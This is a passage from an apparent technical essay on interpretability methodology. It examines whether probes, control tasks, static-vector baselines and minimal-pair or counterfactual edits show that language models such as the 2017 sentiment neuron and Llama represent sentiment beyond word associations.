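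They also warned that language models' knowledge of geography might not be learned in this sense. Barenholtz (2026) has since found in *World Properties without World Models* that averaged static word vectors explain about half the variance in the coordinates of places, compared with nearly 90% for activations from Meta's Llama-2. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces such map-like structure to how often place names occur together, which depends mainly on the distance between the places.

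Whether the sentiment neuron counts as learned depends on which functions $h$ of the text count as equally simple to $g$. Since $g$ picks out one coordinate, its closest counterpart picks out one character of the review. No single character reveals the sentiment, so the unit is learned. A weighted sum over characters and their positions does little better, because it can't add points for "great" wherever the word appears. But a unit that only tallied words would also be learned by this standard, since a network that reads characters has to find the words first. To distinguish a tally from anything richer, $h$ must be allowed to count words, or even short sequences of words.

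### The unit against counts of word sequences

Radford and colleagues compared their unit with a classifier of this kind from *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues, 2014), which used single words, pairs and triples. For each one, Mesnil and colleagues calculated the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in favourable training reviews to its frequency in unfavourable ones. A linear classifier then weighed the items that occurred in a review. These log-ratios are the same kind of quantity as the contributions of "great" and "terrible" to the running total, but the pairs also let the classifier treat "not good" differently from "good".

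| | Single words | Word sequences | Sentiment unit | All 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.61% | 91.87% | 92.30% | 92.88% |
| Yelp | 93.66% | 95.64% | 93.67% | 95.22% |

The Yelp classifier used the 500,000 most frequent sequences of up to five words. The unit's Yelp score comes from Chada, who may have used a different set of test reviews.

On IMDB, the unit beat the word sequences by 0.43 points, or about 108 of the 25,000 test reviews. On Yelp, the word sequences beat the whole network. Neither result shows whether the unit is learned, because that depends on whether $h$ and the unit have the same value on each text, and two classifiers can be equally accurate but make quite different mistakes.

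On IMDB, the unit made 1,925 errors and the word-sequence classifier about 2,030. With only two labels, they disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong, so the number of disagreements depends on how far the errors overlap:

| Overlap of the errors | Both wrong | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 1,925 | about 110 (0.4%) |
| What chance would give | about 160 | about 3,640 (14.6%) |
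| None | 0 | about 3,960 (15.8%) |

The published accuracies are compatible with both the largest possible overlap between the unit's errors and the classifier's and no overlap at all. The two would almost always agree in the first case, while in the second the unit would be right on every review the classifier got wrong.

Thousands of disagreements would not prove that the unit is learned, because the condition excludes every function in the class, and this classifier is only one of them. Mesnil and colleagues fitted their weights to IMDB's labels. A tally with other weights, perhaps ones suited to reviews of kitchen equipment, might match the unit much better. A proper test would require training a word-sequence model to predict the unit's value on each review, then checking it on new reviews. If the part of the value that the model can't predict still helps to predict writers' scores,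 the unit contains information about sentiment that a weighted tally of short word sequences doesn't supply.

Hewitt and colleagues measure this kind of extra information by training one probe on a baseline, such as word vectors, and another on the baseline and the activations together, then subtracting the first probe's performance from the second's. Comparing the activations alone with the baseline can be badly misleading. Suppose a tally is right on 90 of 100 reviews. A unit's activation is 1 on the favourable reviews among the other ten, −1 on the unfavourable ones, and 0 on the 90 the tally gets right. Alone, the unit is right on about 55 reviews, the ten plus half of the other 90 by guessing, which is 35 fewer than the tally. But adding the unit to the tally with enough weight gets all 100 right.

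Hewitt and colleagues applied their method to SST and ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers. ELMo's two contextual layers added 0.17 and 0.13 bits of usable information about sentiment to what its static word vectors supplied. The labels contain about 1 bit, so context contributed a modest amount. The baseline was an average of word vectors, which is easier to improve on than counts of word sequences.

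Mesnil and colleagues provide indirect evidence that recurrent networks and word-sequence classifiers fail on different reviews. They trained one recurrent language model on favourable reviews and another on unfavourable ones, then labelled each test review according to which model gave it the higher probability. This method was only 86.6% accurate, but combining it with the word-sequence classifier raised the classifier's accuracy from 91.87% to 92.13%, so the networks must have captured something the classifier missed. The classifier mislabelled a review that praises a Hindi film for having "no stupidity like songs", which would be a good test for the sentiment unit.

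Networks trained on sentiment labels show how much the answer can depend on the class of functions. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, a tally of single words scored 93.57% on Yelp and the best recurrent network scored 95.84%. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the accuracy of such networks by about four points but can't affect a tally, so these networks were doing more than tallying single words. When the researchers let about 400 modifier words, such as "not" and "extremely", change the weights of the words after them, and let words have different weights near the beginning and end of a review, the tally reached 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the network. On IMDB, this richer tally beat the network that had been best on Yelp, 90.75% to 89.63%. These accuracies don't prove that the richer tally computes what the network does,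 but they make it much more plausible.

If we keep enlarging the class of functions, it eventually contains functions as complicated as the network, and then nothing counts as learned. Calling a feature learned is therefore meaningful only *relative to* a particular class, such as functions of single words or of sequences of up to three words.

Following *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Li and colleagues suggest another comparison for cases where the classes are hard to match. They replace $f_1$ with a random function that outputs the same number of values, and check whether a simple function of those values can reproduce the feature. The result depends on the random function's input. The untrained sentence encoders in *No Training Required* (2019) did surprisingly well, but their inputs were word vectors that other programs had already learned, which a random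 network that reads characters doesn't have.

### Emergent

A network may also represent a property simply because its output has to contain it. If engineers train a network to output sentiment labels, it is no surprise to find sentiment in its activations. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no function $r$ in a class of simple functions of the output satisfies

$$r(f_2(z)) = g(z)$$

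(They don't mean that the property appears suddenly during training, which is another common use of the word.)

OpenAI's network outputs probabilities for the next character, so its sentiment unit probably meets this condition at many points in a review. After "the packag", for example, nearly all the probability should go to "e", whatever the writer thinks. But the sentence-completion trick works here too. If we add "Overall, this product is" to the end of a review, the probability of "g" (for "great") minus that of "t" (for "terrible") should give a rough sentiment score.

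Saunshi and colleagues used this trick on GPT-2 with short lists of words. They also tested a summary of all the model's next-word probabilities, which they made by averaging its word vectors, weighting each by the predicted probability of that word. A linear classifier trained on this summary scored 83.3% on SST without a prompt, compared with 87.5% for the final activation. With a prompt, the scores were 87.3% and 89.4%. On the five-grade version of the task, the gap with a prompt was only 0.8 points.

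Strictly speaking, a prompt changes the comparison, because $f_2$ goes straight from the activations at the end of the review to the next-character probabilities, whereas the network has to process more text to respond to a prompt. If this extra processing counts as part of $f_2$, sentiment is largely readable from the output and is hardly emergent; otherwise, it can still be emergent. The first reading seems closer to the purpose of the condition. Nobody trained the network to report sentiment, but predicting reviews includes predicting words of praise and blame, which explains why a language model would learn sentiment and makes it less surprising that it did.

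The choice of which functions count as simple can also decide whether a direction is emergent, whatever it represents. In current language models, the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities is a linear function of the final activation. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the activation has numbers, so the log-ratios generally determine the whole activation. If $r$ may be any linear function of the log-probabilities, no direction in the final activation is emergent. The 2017 network had 4,096 units but at most 256 possible next bytes, so most directions in its activation can't be recovered this way.

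### Causal

Neither condition guarantees that the network uses the representation. Li and colleagues call a world model *causally complete* if $M$ alone determines the output, so that for some function $\psi$

$$f_2(z) = \psi(g(z))$$

This is possible for small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles, but a writer's sentiment doesn't determine the next character. Their weaker condition requires $M$ to determine only some aspect of the output. If $a$ is the function that extracts this aspect, then

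$$a(f_2(z)) = \psi(g(z))$$

The aspect must also vary from text to text, because otherwise a constant $\psi$ would satisfy the equation. For the sentiment neuron, the aspect is how favourable the network's own writing is.

Li and colleagues cite the 2017 steering experiment as evidence that the neuron meets this condition, but they overstate the experiment's strength. They say that human labellers judged the results, whereas nobody rated the samples that Radford and colleagues printed.

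The equation can hold without any causal connection, for example if two units have the same value on every real text and the network uses only one of them. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that no real text produces, which requires an intervention.

This condition is also in tension with emergence. If higher values of $M$ always make the output more favourable, we can reverse $\psi$ and work out $M$ from the output:

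$$g(z) = \psi^{-1}(a(f_2(z)))$$

A representation can then be both causal and emergent only if this way of reading the output does not count as simple. The two conditions are therefore compatible only because they allow functions of different complexity. For the 2017 network, $a$ is plausibly complicated enough, since it involves generating a whole review and having a person judge it.

Intervention tests need simple functions too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that match parts of a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm, then swap those parts between texts to see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The paper proves that an unrestricted matching function can match almost any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, untrained language models passed such a test perfectly for a sentence-completion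 task they could not perform. Linear matching functions avoid this problem but miss whatever a network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between the two kinds of function.

### Tolerance and context

Real networks almost never satisfy such equations exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, with the context determining how close it must be. They add that an approximate match may mean the network combines a world model with cruder rules of thumb.

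The standard for a match matters because the basic definition requires a match, while "learned" and "emergent" require that there be none. A looser standard therefore makes it easier for the unit to count as a model of sentiment but harder for it to count as learned. If a match requires agreement on at least 95% of IMDB reviews, the unit isn't a model of sentiment, since it agrees with the labels on only 92.30%. At 84%, it is a model, but it can't be learned relative to word sequences, because the unit and the word-sequence classifier are accurate enough that they must agree on at least 84.2% of the reviews. At 90%, it is a model, and whether it is learned relative to word sequences depends on how much the two classifiers' errors overlap.

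Finally, a representation may hold only in some contexts. Li and colleagues call a world model *local* if the equations hold for a subset $W'$ of the world, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local models. This seems a reasonable description of a sentiment unit that works on reviews but not on political opinions. The definition also has a loophole, since even a crude word count is a perfect model of sentiment on the reviews it happens to classify correctly. To close it, researchers have to choose the subset before looking at the results and define it independently of them, for example as all English-language product reviews.

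## What it shows that a probe can read sentiment

In Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, a function $g$ reads a property of the world from a network's activations. Researchers usually find such a function by training a probe on some labelled texts and testing it on others. Current models compute one activation per token, so researchers give the probe either the last token's activation or a pooled version of them all, such as the average. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limitations that later work found in this method. High accuracy shows that the labels can be decoded from the activations. How much more it shows depends on how many other ways the probe had of getting the labels right.

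### Why a good fit can be cheap

A linear probe on a 4,096-number activation has 4,097 adjustable values, one weight for each number and a constant $b$. To fit the training texts perfectly, it is enough that for every text $i$

$$w \cdot a_i + b = y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a favourable text and −1 for an unfavourable one. Each text adds one equation. Up to 4,097 texts, there are at least as many unknowns as equations, so a solution exists for *any* labels, provided the activations are in general position (roughly, not specially aligned). In two dimensions the limit is three points. A straight line can separate three points in every possible way unless they lie on a line, but it can't separate the corners of a square if opposite corners share a label.

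Above the limit, a linear classifier gradually loses the ability to fit arbitrary labels. With 8,194 texts, it can still fit half of all possible labellings perfectly. SST's usual training set has only 6,920 sentences, few enough for the classifier to fit almost every possible labelling. A probe could therefore score 100% on these training sentences even if their labels were assigned by coin toss.

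Testing a probe on held-out texts exposes this kind of fit. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on a small Llama model to sort 4,000 descriptions of situations into ten emotions. The best probe classified 63.6% of the held-out descriptions correctly. When they shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

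Trying many probes and reporting the best one causes a milder version of the problem, because the best score is partly due to luck. Bollepally and colleagues therefore chose the layer using only the training texts, where the best probe scored 65.6% in cross-validation, and then tested it once.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that does well on new texts may still have memorised the sentiment of individual words. Most words in a new review also appear in the training reviews, so a probe that has stored a label for words like "superb" will often be right.

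John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed control tasks to measure this ability in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. Here is an invented example for a probe that has to say whether a word expresses approval:

| Word | Context | Real label | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|
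| love | I love this kettle | Approval | None |
| love | This is a love story | None | None |
| kettle | I love this kettle | None | Approval |
| kettle | The kettle leaks | None | Approval |

The random labels have nothing to do with meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. If 95% of the test words also occurred in training, perfect memorisation would score 97.5%: all of the familiar words and half of the others. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

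$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose probe A scores 90% on the real task and 60% on the control task, while probe B scores 92% and 88%. B is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 4 points and A's is 30. B is so good at memorising words that we can learn little about the network from its 92%, so A's result is the better evidence.

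Hewitt and Liang found a contrast like this when they trained probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo's first contextual layer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The neural probe often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself. An experimenter might then wrongly credit ELMo with combining them.

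Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The untrained network in this comparison had random weights, but its input was ELMo's own static word vectors:

| Source of the activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes are most accurate on the first layer, and on the second they are hardly more accurate than on an untrained network. But the control scores show that individual words are hardest to recognise in the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on information other than word identity.

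*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. This is a fair complaint against treating selectivity as a measure of linguistic knowledge, because low selectivity shows only that a probe could have relied on memorised words.

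Sentiment labels usually apply to whole texts, so the control needs adapting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". If each review were labeled at random, any probe would score about 50% on new reviews, and selectivity would be the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus 50 points. A closer counterpart to the original would give every word a random score and label each review by the total of its words' scores. A probe that did well on this task could learn to add up arbitrary word scores, so it could also have learned to tally positive and negative words.

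### Sentiment and emotion in Llama models

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed three Llama models of about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They used three sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative (SST, Rotten Tomatoes and a sample of short IMDB reviews) and a set of texts labelled with six emotions. They tried twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of pooling the tokens. The most successful pooling method combined the lists of each coordinate's average, highest and lowest values over the text. They also asked the models directly for the answer, using three styles of prompt.

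Layer numbers start at 0, the output of the first layer, and the models have 16, 28 and 32 layers:

| Model and dataset | Best probe (layer) | Best last-token probe (layer) | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, SST | 94.50% (10) | 93.52% (8) | 72.10% |
| 3B, SST | 95.94% (5) | 95.22% (13) | 91.54% |
| 8B, SST | 96.05% (3) | 95.33% (14) | 93.41% |
| 1B, emotions | 78.80% (1) | 68.30% (7) | 34.75% |
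| 3B, emotions | 82.20% (1) | 69.40% (4) | 46.45% |
| 8B, emotions | 86.85% (0) | 68.85% (4) | 56.05% |

The probes beat the prompts in every case, but the comparison was uneven. An SST probe learned from 6,920 labelled sentences, while the prompts contained two examples or none. One prompt style told the model to reason step by step "privately" and output only a digit, so it couldn't write out any reasoning. With that prompt, the 1B model scored 49.92% on SST, no better than guessing. Still, the comparison shows that a small model's activations can contain much more information about sentiment than its answers do. In the 8B model, the gap between probe and prompt on SST is only 2.6 points.

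Di Palma and colleagues conclude that sentiment is easiest to read in the middle layers and emotion in the early ones. The last-token probes support the claim about sentiment, but the best probes don't. On SST, the probe on the 8B model's layer 3 classified about one more test sentence correctly than the probe on layer 14. On IMDB, layer 4 beat layer 16 by two reviews out of 7,000. These differences are too small to show which layer is best, especially since the paper lists no separate validation set for choosing among the model's 2,304 possible probes (twelve classifiers, six pooling methods and 32 layers).

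Pooled probes probably succeed in early layers because they can more or less read the words themselves. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes can identify the input token very accurately in the earliest layers, and a pooled probe uses every token. The emotion results seem to fit this explanation, since the 8B model's best probe used the output of the first layer, and probes limited to the last token were 18 points worse.

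SST sentences usually end with a full stop, which has the same static vector after praise as after a complaint. Unlike a pooled probe, a probe on that last token can succeed only if the network has carried information there from the earlier words. In the 8B model, the last-token probe was right 95.33% of the time, so the network itself gathers evidence about sentiment in one place. This makes the last-token score better evidence than the slightly higher pooled score, although a network that gathered only a word tally there would also pass the test.

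### How far static word vectors get

Di Palma and colleagues report neither a control task nor a comparison with static vectors. Conneau and Kiela (2018) report static-vector results on two of the same datasets in *SentEval*. They averaged the vectors of each text's words and trained a logistic regression on the result. With the better of two standard sets of vectors, it scored 82.3% on SST and 78.2% on Rotten Tomatoes. The 8B Llama model's best probes scored 96.05% and 92.03%, about 14 points higher on each. These gaps are approximate because the training and test sets differ somewhat.

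A linear probe on averaged static vectors is a word tally. If a text has $n$ words with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, then

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w \cdot v_i) + b$$

Each word adds a fixed amount, $w \cdot v_i$, regardless of the words around it. Unlike an ordinary tally of words, this one can score words that never occurred in the probe's training texts, because words with similar vectors get similar scores.

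Guessing gets 50% on SST. The tally improves on that by 32 points and the Llama probe by 46, so the tally achieves about 70% of the probe's gain. But the tally's error rate is 17.7% and the probe's is 4%, so context removes more than three-quarters of the errors. Reporting only one of these comparisons can make the network look trivial or impressive, depending on which is chosen.

Other models show the same mixture. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. In the two largest, with 7 and 8 billion weights, sentiment probes scored 86% to 89% at layer 0 and over 97% at their peak. For the ten emotions that Bollepally and colleagues studied, classifiers scored 54.6% using only word counts, 54.5% using the model's input embeddings, and 63.6% using its best layer. Context didn't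 help to distinguish "afraid" from "terrified", but it raised accuracy on "furious" against "grateful" from 87.5% to 98.0%. This was the largest gain among the pairs they report, which is encouraging for anyone looking for sentiment because the two emotions have opposite valence.

A probe can predict sentiment better than chance even from an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) showed this with a simple probe, a BERT network with random weights and 300 IMDB sentences. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. A random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the word "great", so averaging its activations gives a probe rough information about which words a sentence contains.

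### The argument from static vectors

Barenholtz turned this baseline into a general argument about what decoding can prove, and tested it on published claims about places, dates, pain and emotions. The emotion test is the closest to sentiment. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had found directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym.

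Those stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written under the same instructions, covering 12 emotions and 100 topics. Barenholtz represented each story as the average of its words' static vectors. To get a direction for fear, for example, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the frightened characters' stories and subtracted the average for the other stories, after removing the main ways in which neutral dialogues vary. The test used 188 stories on 25 new topics.

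The score is the AUC, the probability that a random story about the emotion projects further along that emotion's direction than a random story about another emotion. If two fear stories have projections of 3 and 1 and two other stories have projections of 2 and 0, the fear story projects further in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Barenholtz also built a second direction for each emotion without any stories, from the static vector of the emotion's name minus the average vector of the other eleven names:

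| Static vectors | Direction from stories | Direction from the emotion's name |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.838 | 0.752 |
| Word2Vec | 0.873 | 0.779 |
| fastText | 0.876 | 0.802 |

The story directions also picked the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Banning the word "desperate" still leaves arrests, lost jobs and departing wives, which appear near "desperate" in ordinary text.

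Both columns come from static vectors, so the advantage of the story directions (between 0.04 and 0.13 by the 95% intervals) does not show that a language model outperforms word associations. The test shows how much of the decoding word associations can reproduce. Barenholtz reports no language-model score for these stories, so the test does not show how much better a language model would do.

The argument has four premises:

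1. A probe can read a property from a language model's activations on new texts.
2. This is good evidence that the model represents the property beyond word associations only if word associations alone would not give a similar result.
3. Static vectors contain only fixed word associations, since they ignore both context and word order.
4. The same kind of probe also succeeds on static vectors.

Decoding sentiment with a probe doesn't by itself show that the model has more than word associations, though Barenholtz doesn't conclude that these are all models have.

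The first and third premises are hard to dispute. The second is the ordinary rule of evidence that a result two hypotheses predict equally well can't decide between them. The fourth limits the argument, because success comes in degrees. Static vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models on the same sentences. Static vectors also had trouble distinguishing pain from intense *positive* experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg, who wrote the sentences, reported that all 25 language models separated the two. So the argument shows that decoding above chance doesn't prove a richer representation, but it doesn't account for a large advantage over static vectors.

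### What the remaining gap might contain

Some of a language model's advantage may come from better word associations. These models are trained on more text than most static vectors, and their activations for a word can differ depending on its sense.

Barenholtz examined this possibility most closely with places. Averaged static vectors don't distinguish between the different places called Springfield. When Barenholtz replaced them with static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, a probe could explain 79% of the variation in coordinates, up from 61–66%. This matched Pythia-2.8B, though Llama-2-7B reached about 90%. Much of the apparent benefit of context therefore came from identifying which place the name meant. The counterpart for sentiment would be separate static vectors for "love" as a verdict and "love" as a genre. Using them would considerably improve a method that still only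 tallies words.

The models' advantage on places also came mostly from coarse sorting. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would explain about 96% of the variation. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. A similar test for sentiment would check whether a probe can rank favourable sentences by how favourable they are, which SST's slider ratings make possible. A probe's accuracy on positive and negative labels doesn't measure this finer ordering.

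The rest of the gap may come from combining words, as when "not" reverses "great" or a final clause cancels a paragraph of praise. Researchers can't separate this effect from that of better word senses using either Hewitt and colleagues' measurements on ELMo or the 14-point gap on SST. They need sentences that contain the same words but differ in sentiment because the words are combined differently.

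### Could word statistics already contain the concept?

A defender of the probing results can question the contrast between representing a concept and merely recording word associations. If a writer's attitude affects which words appear together, a record of word associations is partly a record of that attitude.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* supports this reply with evidence about time. Static word vectors arrange the months in a circle, and the circle survived when the researchers deleted the information about how often months occur together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and how often they occur with each month was enough to recover the order.

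A simplified version of the paper's model shows how this would work for sentiment, which the paper doesn't test. Let the attitude $s$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose it changes the probability of word $i$ to $P(i)(1 + g_i s)$. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over both attitudes gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + g_i g_j)$$

If $g$ is 0.6 for "superb", 0.5 for "recommend" and −0.5 for "refund", then "superb" appears with "recommend" 1.3 times as often as it would by chance, and with "refund" 0.7 times as often. A method that compresses these frequencies into vectors will recover something close to $g$, the measure of how strongly each word indicates the attitude, without ever observing the attitude itself.

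The reply is right that word statistics can reflect a hidden cause. But if that is enough for discovery, a table of word frequencies would also count as having discovered sentiment, and the discovery would not be special to language models. Also, $g$ describes words rather than texts. A table of static vectors contains no state that represents a particular writer's attitude until a researcher averages the vectors for that writer's text. Llama's last-token activation does contain such a state, which the network computes without the researcher's help. This distinguishes it from the static baseline, even if the network computes the state by adding up contributions from individual words.

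### What a probe result can support

A linear classifier trained on the 8B Llama model's last-token activations can recover readers' positive or negative labels for short film reviews about 95% of the time. Because the reviews were held out from training, this accuracy supports the claim that the labels are decodable. Classifiers that use averaged static vectors are much less accurate, so the comparison also supports the claim that context contributes.

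Testing a probe on ordinary reviews can't establish which property it follows. If the readers' verdict and the balance of pleasant and unpleasant words disagreed on only 3% of the test sentences, a probe that perfectly followed the wrong one would still score 97%, higher than any score in the Llama table. A larger test set of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it as an error to treat a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes the concept.

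A probe's failure is also weak evidence that a model does not represent sentiment. Suppose two units are both at 1 or both at −1 on favourable texts, and have opposite signs, one at 1 and the other at −1, on unfavourable ones. These four combinations form the corners of a square, with matching labels at opposite corners, so no linear probe can separate the two classes, even though the two units determine the label exactly. A small neural network could easily learn to read the label from them, but such probes are also better at memorising words, so its success would need a stricter control.

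## Separating sentiment from surface cues by changing the text

Experimenters can separate a text's verdict from its pleasant or unpleasant wording by writing their own texts. They change one while keeping the other fixed, and see which change affects the model's score.

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two tests that use minimal pairs. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label, and the model passes if its answer reverses too. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, and the model passes if its answer stays the same. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful", they were running roughly an invariance test.

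A word tally can pass both tests if the changes are badly chosen. Replacing "superb" with "awful" reverses both the verdict and the tally, and replacing "kettle" with "toaster" changes neither. The changes therefore need to vary the wording and the verdict independently.

### A two-by-two set of sentences

The invented sentences below combine pleasant or unpleasant wording with a favourable or unfavourable verdict on the kettle, the film, the hotel or the new phone. There are four for each combination:

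| Wording | Favourable verdict | Unfavourable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Everything about this kettle is sturdy and handsome. | Nothing about this kettle is sturdy or handsome. |
| Pleasant | I expected a charming, clever film, and that is what I got. | I expected a charming, clever film, and that is not what I got. |
| Pleasant | My brother called the hotel clean and friendly, and it is. | My brother called the hotel clean and friendly, and it isn't. |
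| Pleasant | Compared with my old phone, this one is quick and elegant. | Compared with this phone, my old one is quick and elegant. |
| Unpleasant | Nothing about this kettle is flimsy or ugly. | Everything about this kettle is flimsy and ugly. |
| Unpleasant | I expected a dull, clumsy film, and that is not what I got. | I expected a dull, clumsy film, and that is what I got. |
| Unpleasant | My brother called the hotel dirty and noisy, and it isn't. | My brother called the hotel dirty and noisy, and it is. |
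| Unpleasant | Compared with this phone, my old one is slow and bulky. | Compared with my old phone, this one is slow and bulky. |

Each sentence has two pleasant or two unpleasant adjectives. A tally that adds 1 for a pleasant word and subtracts 1 for an unpleasant one therefore gives 2 or −2. Suppose a true sentiment tracker gives 2 to every favourable sentence and −2 to every unfavourable one, and a mixture takes a quarter of its score from the tally and three-quarters from the tracker:

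| Wording, verdict | Word tally | Sentiment tracker | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, favourable (PF) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pleasant, unfavourable (PU) | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Unpleasant, favourable (UF) | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unpleasant, unfavourable (UU) | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Two differences between averages summarise the results. With $s$ for the average score of the four sentences in a cell,

$$\text{verdict effect} = \frac{s_{PF}+s_{UF}}{2}-\frac{s_{PU}+s_{UU}}{2}$$

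$$\text{wording effect} = \frac{s_{PF}+s_{PU}}{2}-\frac{s_{UF}+s_{UU}}{2}$$

The mixture has a verdict effect of 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3 and a wording effect of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, which recovers the proportions of three-quarters and one-quarter. The tally has a verdict effect of 0 and a wording effect of 4, and the tracker has the reverse.

A tally that also subtracts points for "not" and "nothing" does no better. The two columns of sentences contain the same words the same number of times, so any method that adds up fixed word scores has a verdict effect of zero. In the phone sentences, the two sentences in each pair also contain the same words, in a different order.

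The wording effect is harder to interpret because "Nothing about this kettle is flimsy or ugly" is fainter praise than "Everything about this kettle is sturdy and handsome". If readers rated the four cells 2, −1, 1 and −2, a model that tracked readers' verdicts perfectly would have the same scores as the mixture. Researchers therefore need to compare the model's scores with people's ratings of the same sentences, rather than with an ideal of 2 and −2.

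Using another language model to do the rating can make the test easier, because the rater belongs to the same family as the models under test and may discard items that are difficult for all of them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines this problem for pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using individual human judgments of 2,041 pairs.

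### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied the idea to whole reviews. They paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes, and ended up with 2,440 pairs. They then trained classifiers on the originals, the revisions or both. One was a support vector machine (SVM) that sees only which words a review contains and how often, and another was BERT:

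| Training reviews | SVM on originals | SVM on revisions | BERT on originals | BERT on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

When trained on the 1,707 original reviews, the SVM did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned, among other things, to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre when they reversed a review's sentiment, so these words stayed in the revisions and predicted the wrong label. Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the training reviews. The remaining text was compatible with either sentiment, but an SVM trained on it still classified 57.8% of intact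 reviews correctly.

The SVM, which ignores word order, scored 91.2% when trained and tested on revised reviews, slightly better than BERT, so most of the edits must have changed individual words that signal sentiment. The workers' most frequent edits confirm this. To make a review positive, they removed words such as "bad" and "worst" and added "great" and "best". The revised reviews therefore separate sentiment from genre but mostly not from pleasant and unpleasant words. A test that separates sentiment from wording needs edits that keep the pleasant word but change the verdict. Some of the edits did this, for example by turning "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic" or by adding sarcastic quotation marks.

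*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommended that experts make such edits for every test set. It calls a test item and its edited versions a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets them all right. The researchers edited 488 IMDB reviews. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edits, while the researchers' own accuracy barely changed (94.3% and 93.9%).

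BERT was consistent on 77.8% of the pairs. If both accuracies come from the same pairs, this is about the lowest consistency possible, since 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78. BERT must then have got both reviews wrong in almost no pairs, so in nearly every failure it gave both reviews the same label.

These results date from 2019 and 2020, and BERT is small by current standards, but the limitation that Gardner and colleagues point out still applies. If a model fails a contrast set, it draws the line between good and bad reviews in the wrong place, but a model that passes may still be wrong about edits the set doesn't include.

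### Is "excellent" a cue or evidence?

A year later, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, made a much stronger claim: in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is an artefact. The argument runs roughly as follows:

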